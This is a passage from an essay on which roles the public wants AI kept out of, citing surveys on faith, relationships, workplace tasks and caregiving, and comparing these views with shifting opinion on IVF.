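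### What people want AI to leave alone

A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults gives some idea of what people would want to keep. Most were happy for AI to help forecast the weather and develop medicines. But 73 percent said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5 percent expected it to make people better at it.

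Workers draw similar distinctions within their jobs. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The workers favoured automation for 46 percent of tasks overall, but for only 17 percent in arts, design and media. Many seem to want AI to do their paperwork but not the parts of the job they enjoy.

These answers might only reflect doubts about whether AI is good enough. Simon Friis and James Riley tested this in a 2025 Harvard study in which 2,357 Americans judged 940 occupations. Participants supported automating about 30 percent of the occupations with existing AI, and 58 percent when the researchers described an AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. For about 12 percent of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, they found automation morally repugnant however well the machine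 performed.

Much of the public's resistance would therefore probably disappear if machines became good enough. The remaining resistance fits the role standard better than the activity standard, because people care that a person comforts the dying, not only that the dying are comforted.

Such views can change quickly, though. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. By 1978, the year of the first such birth, more than half said they would use the method if they were married and couldn't otherwise have children. People who now object to a machine priest or nurse might change their minds just as fast once their neighbours had one. But in vitro fertilisation still gave couples a child to bring up, whereas a better machine would not give someone the human being she wants at her bedside.
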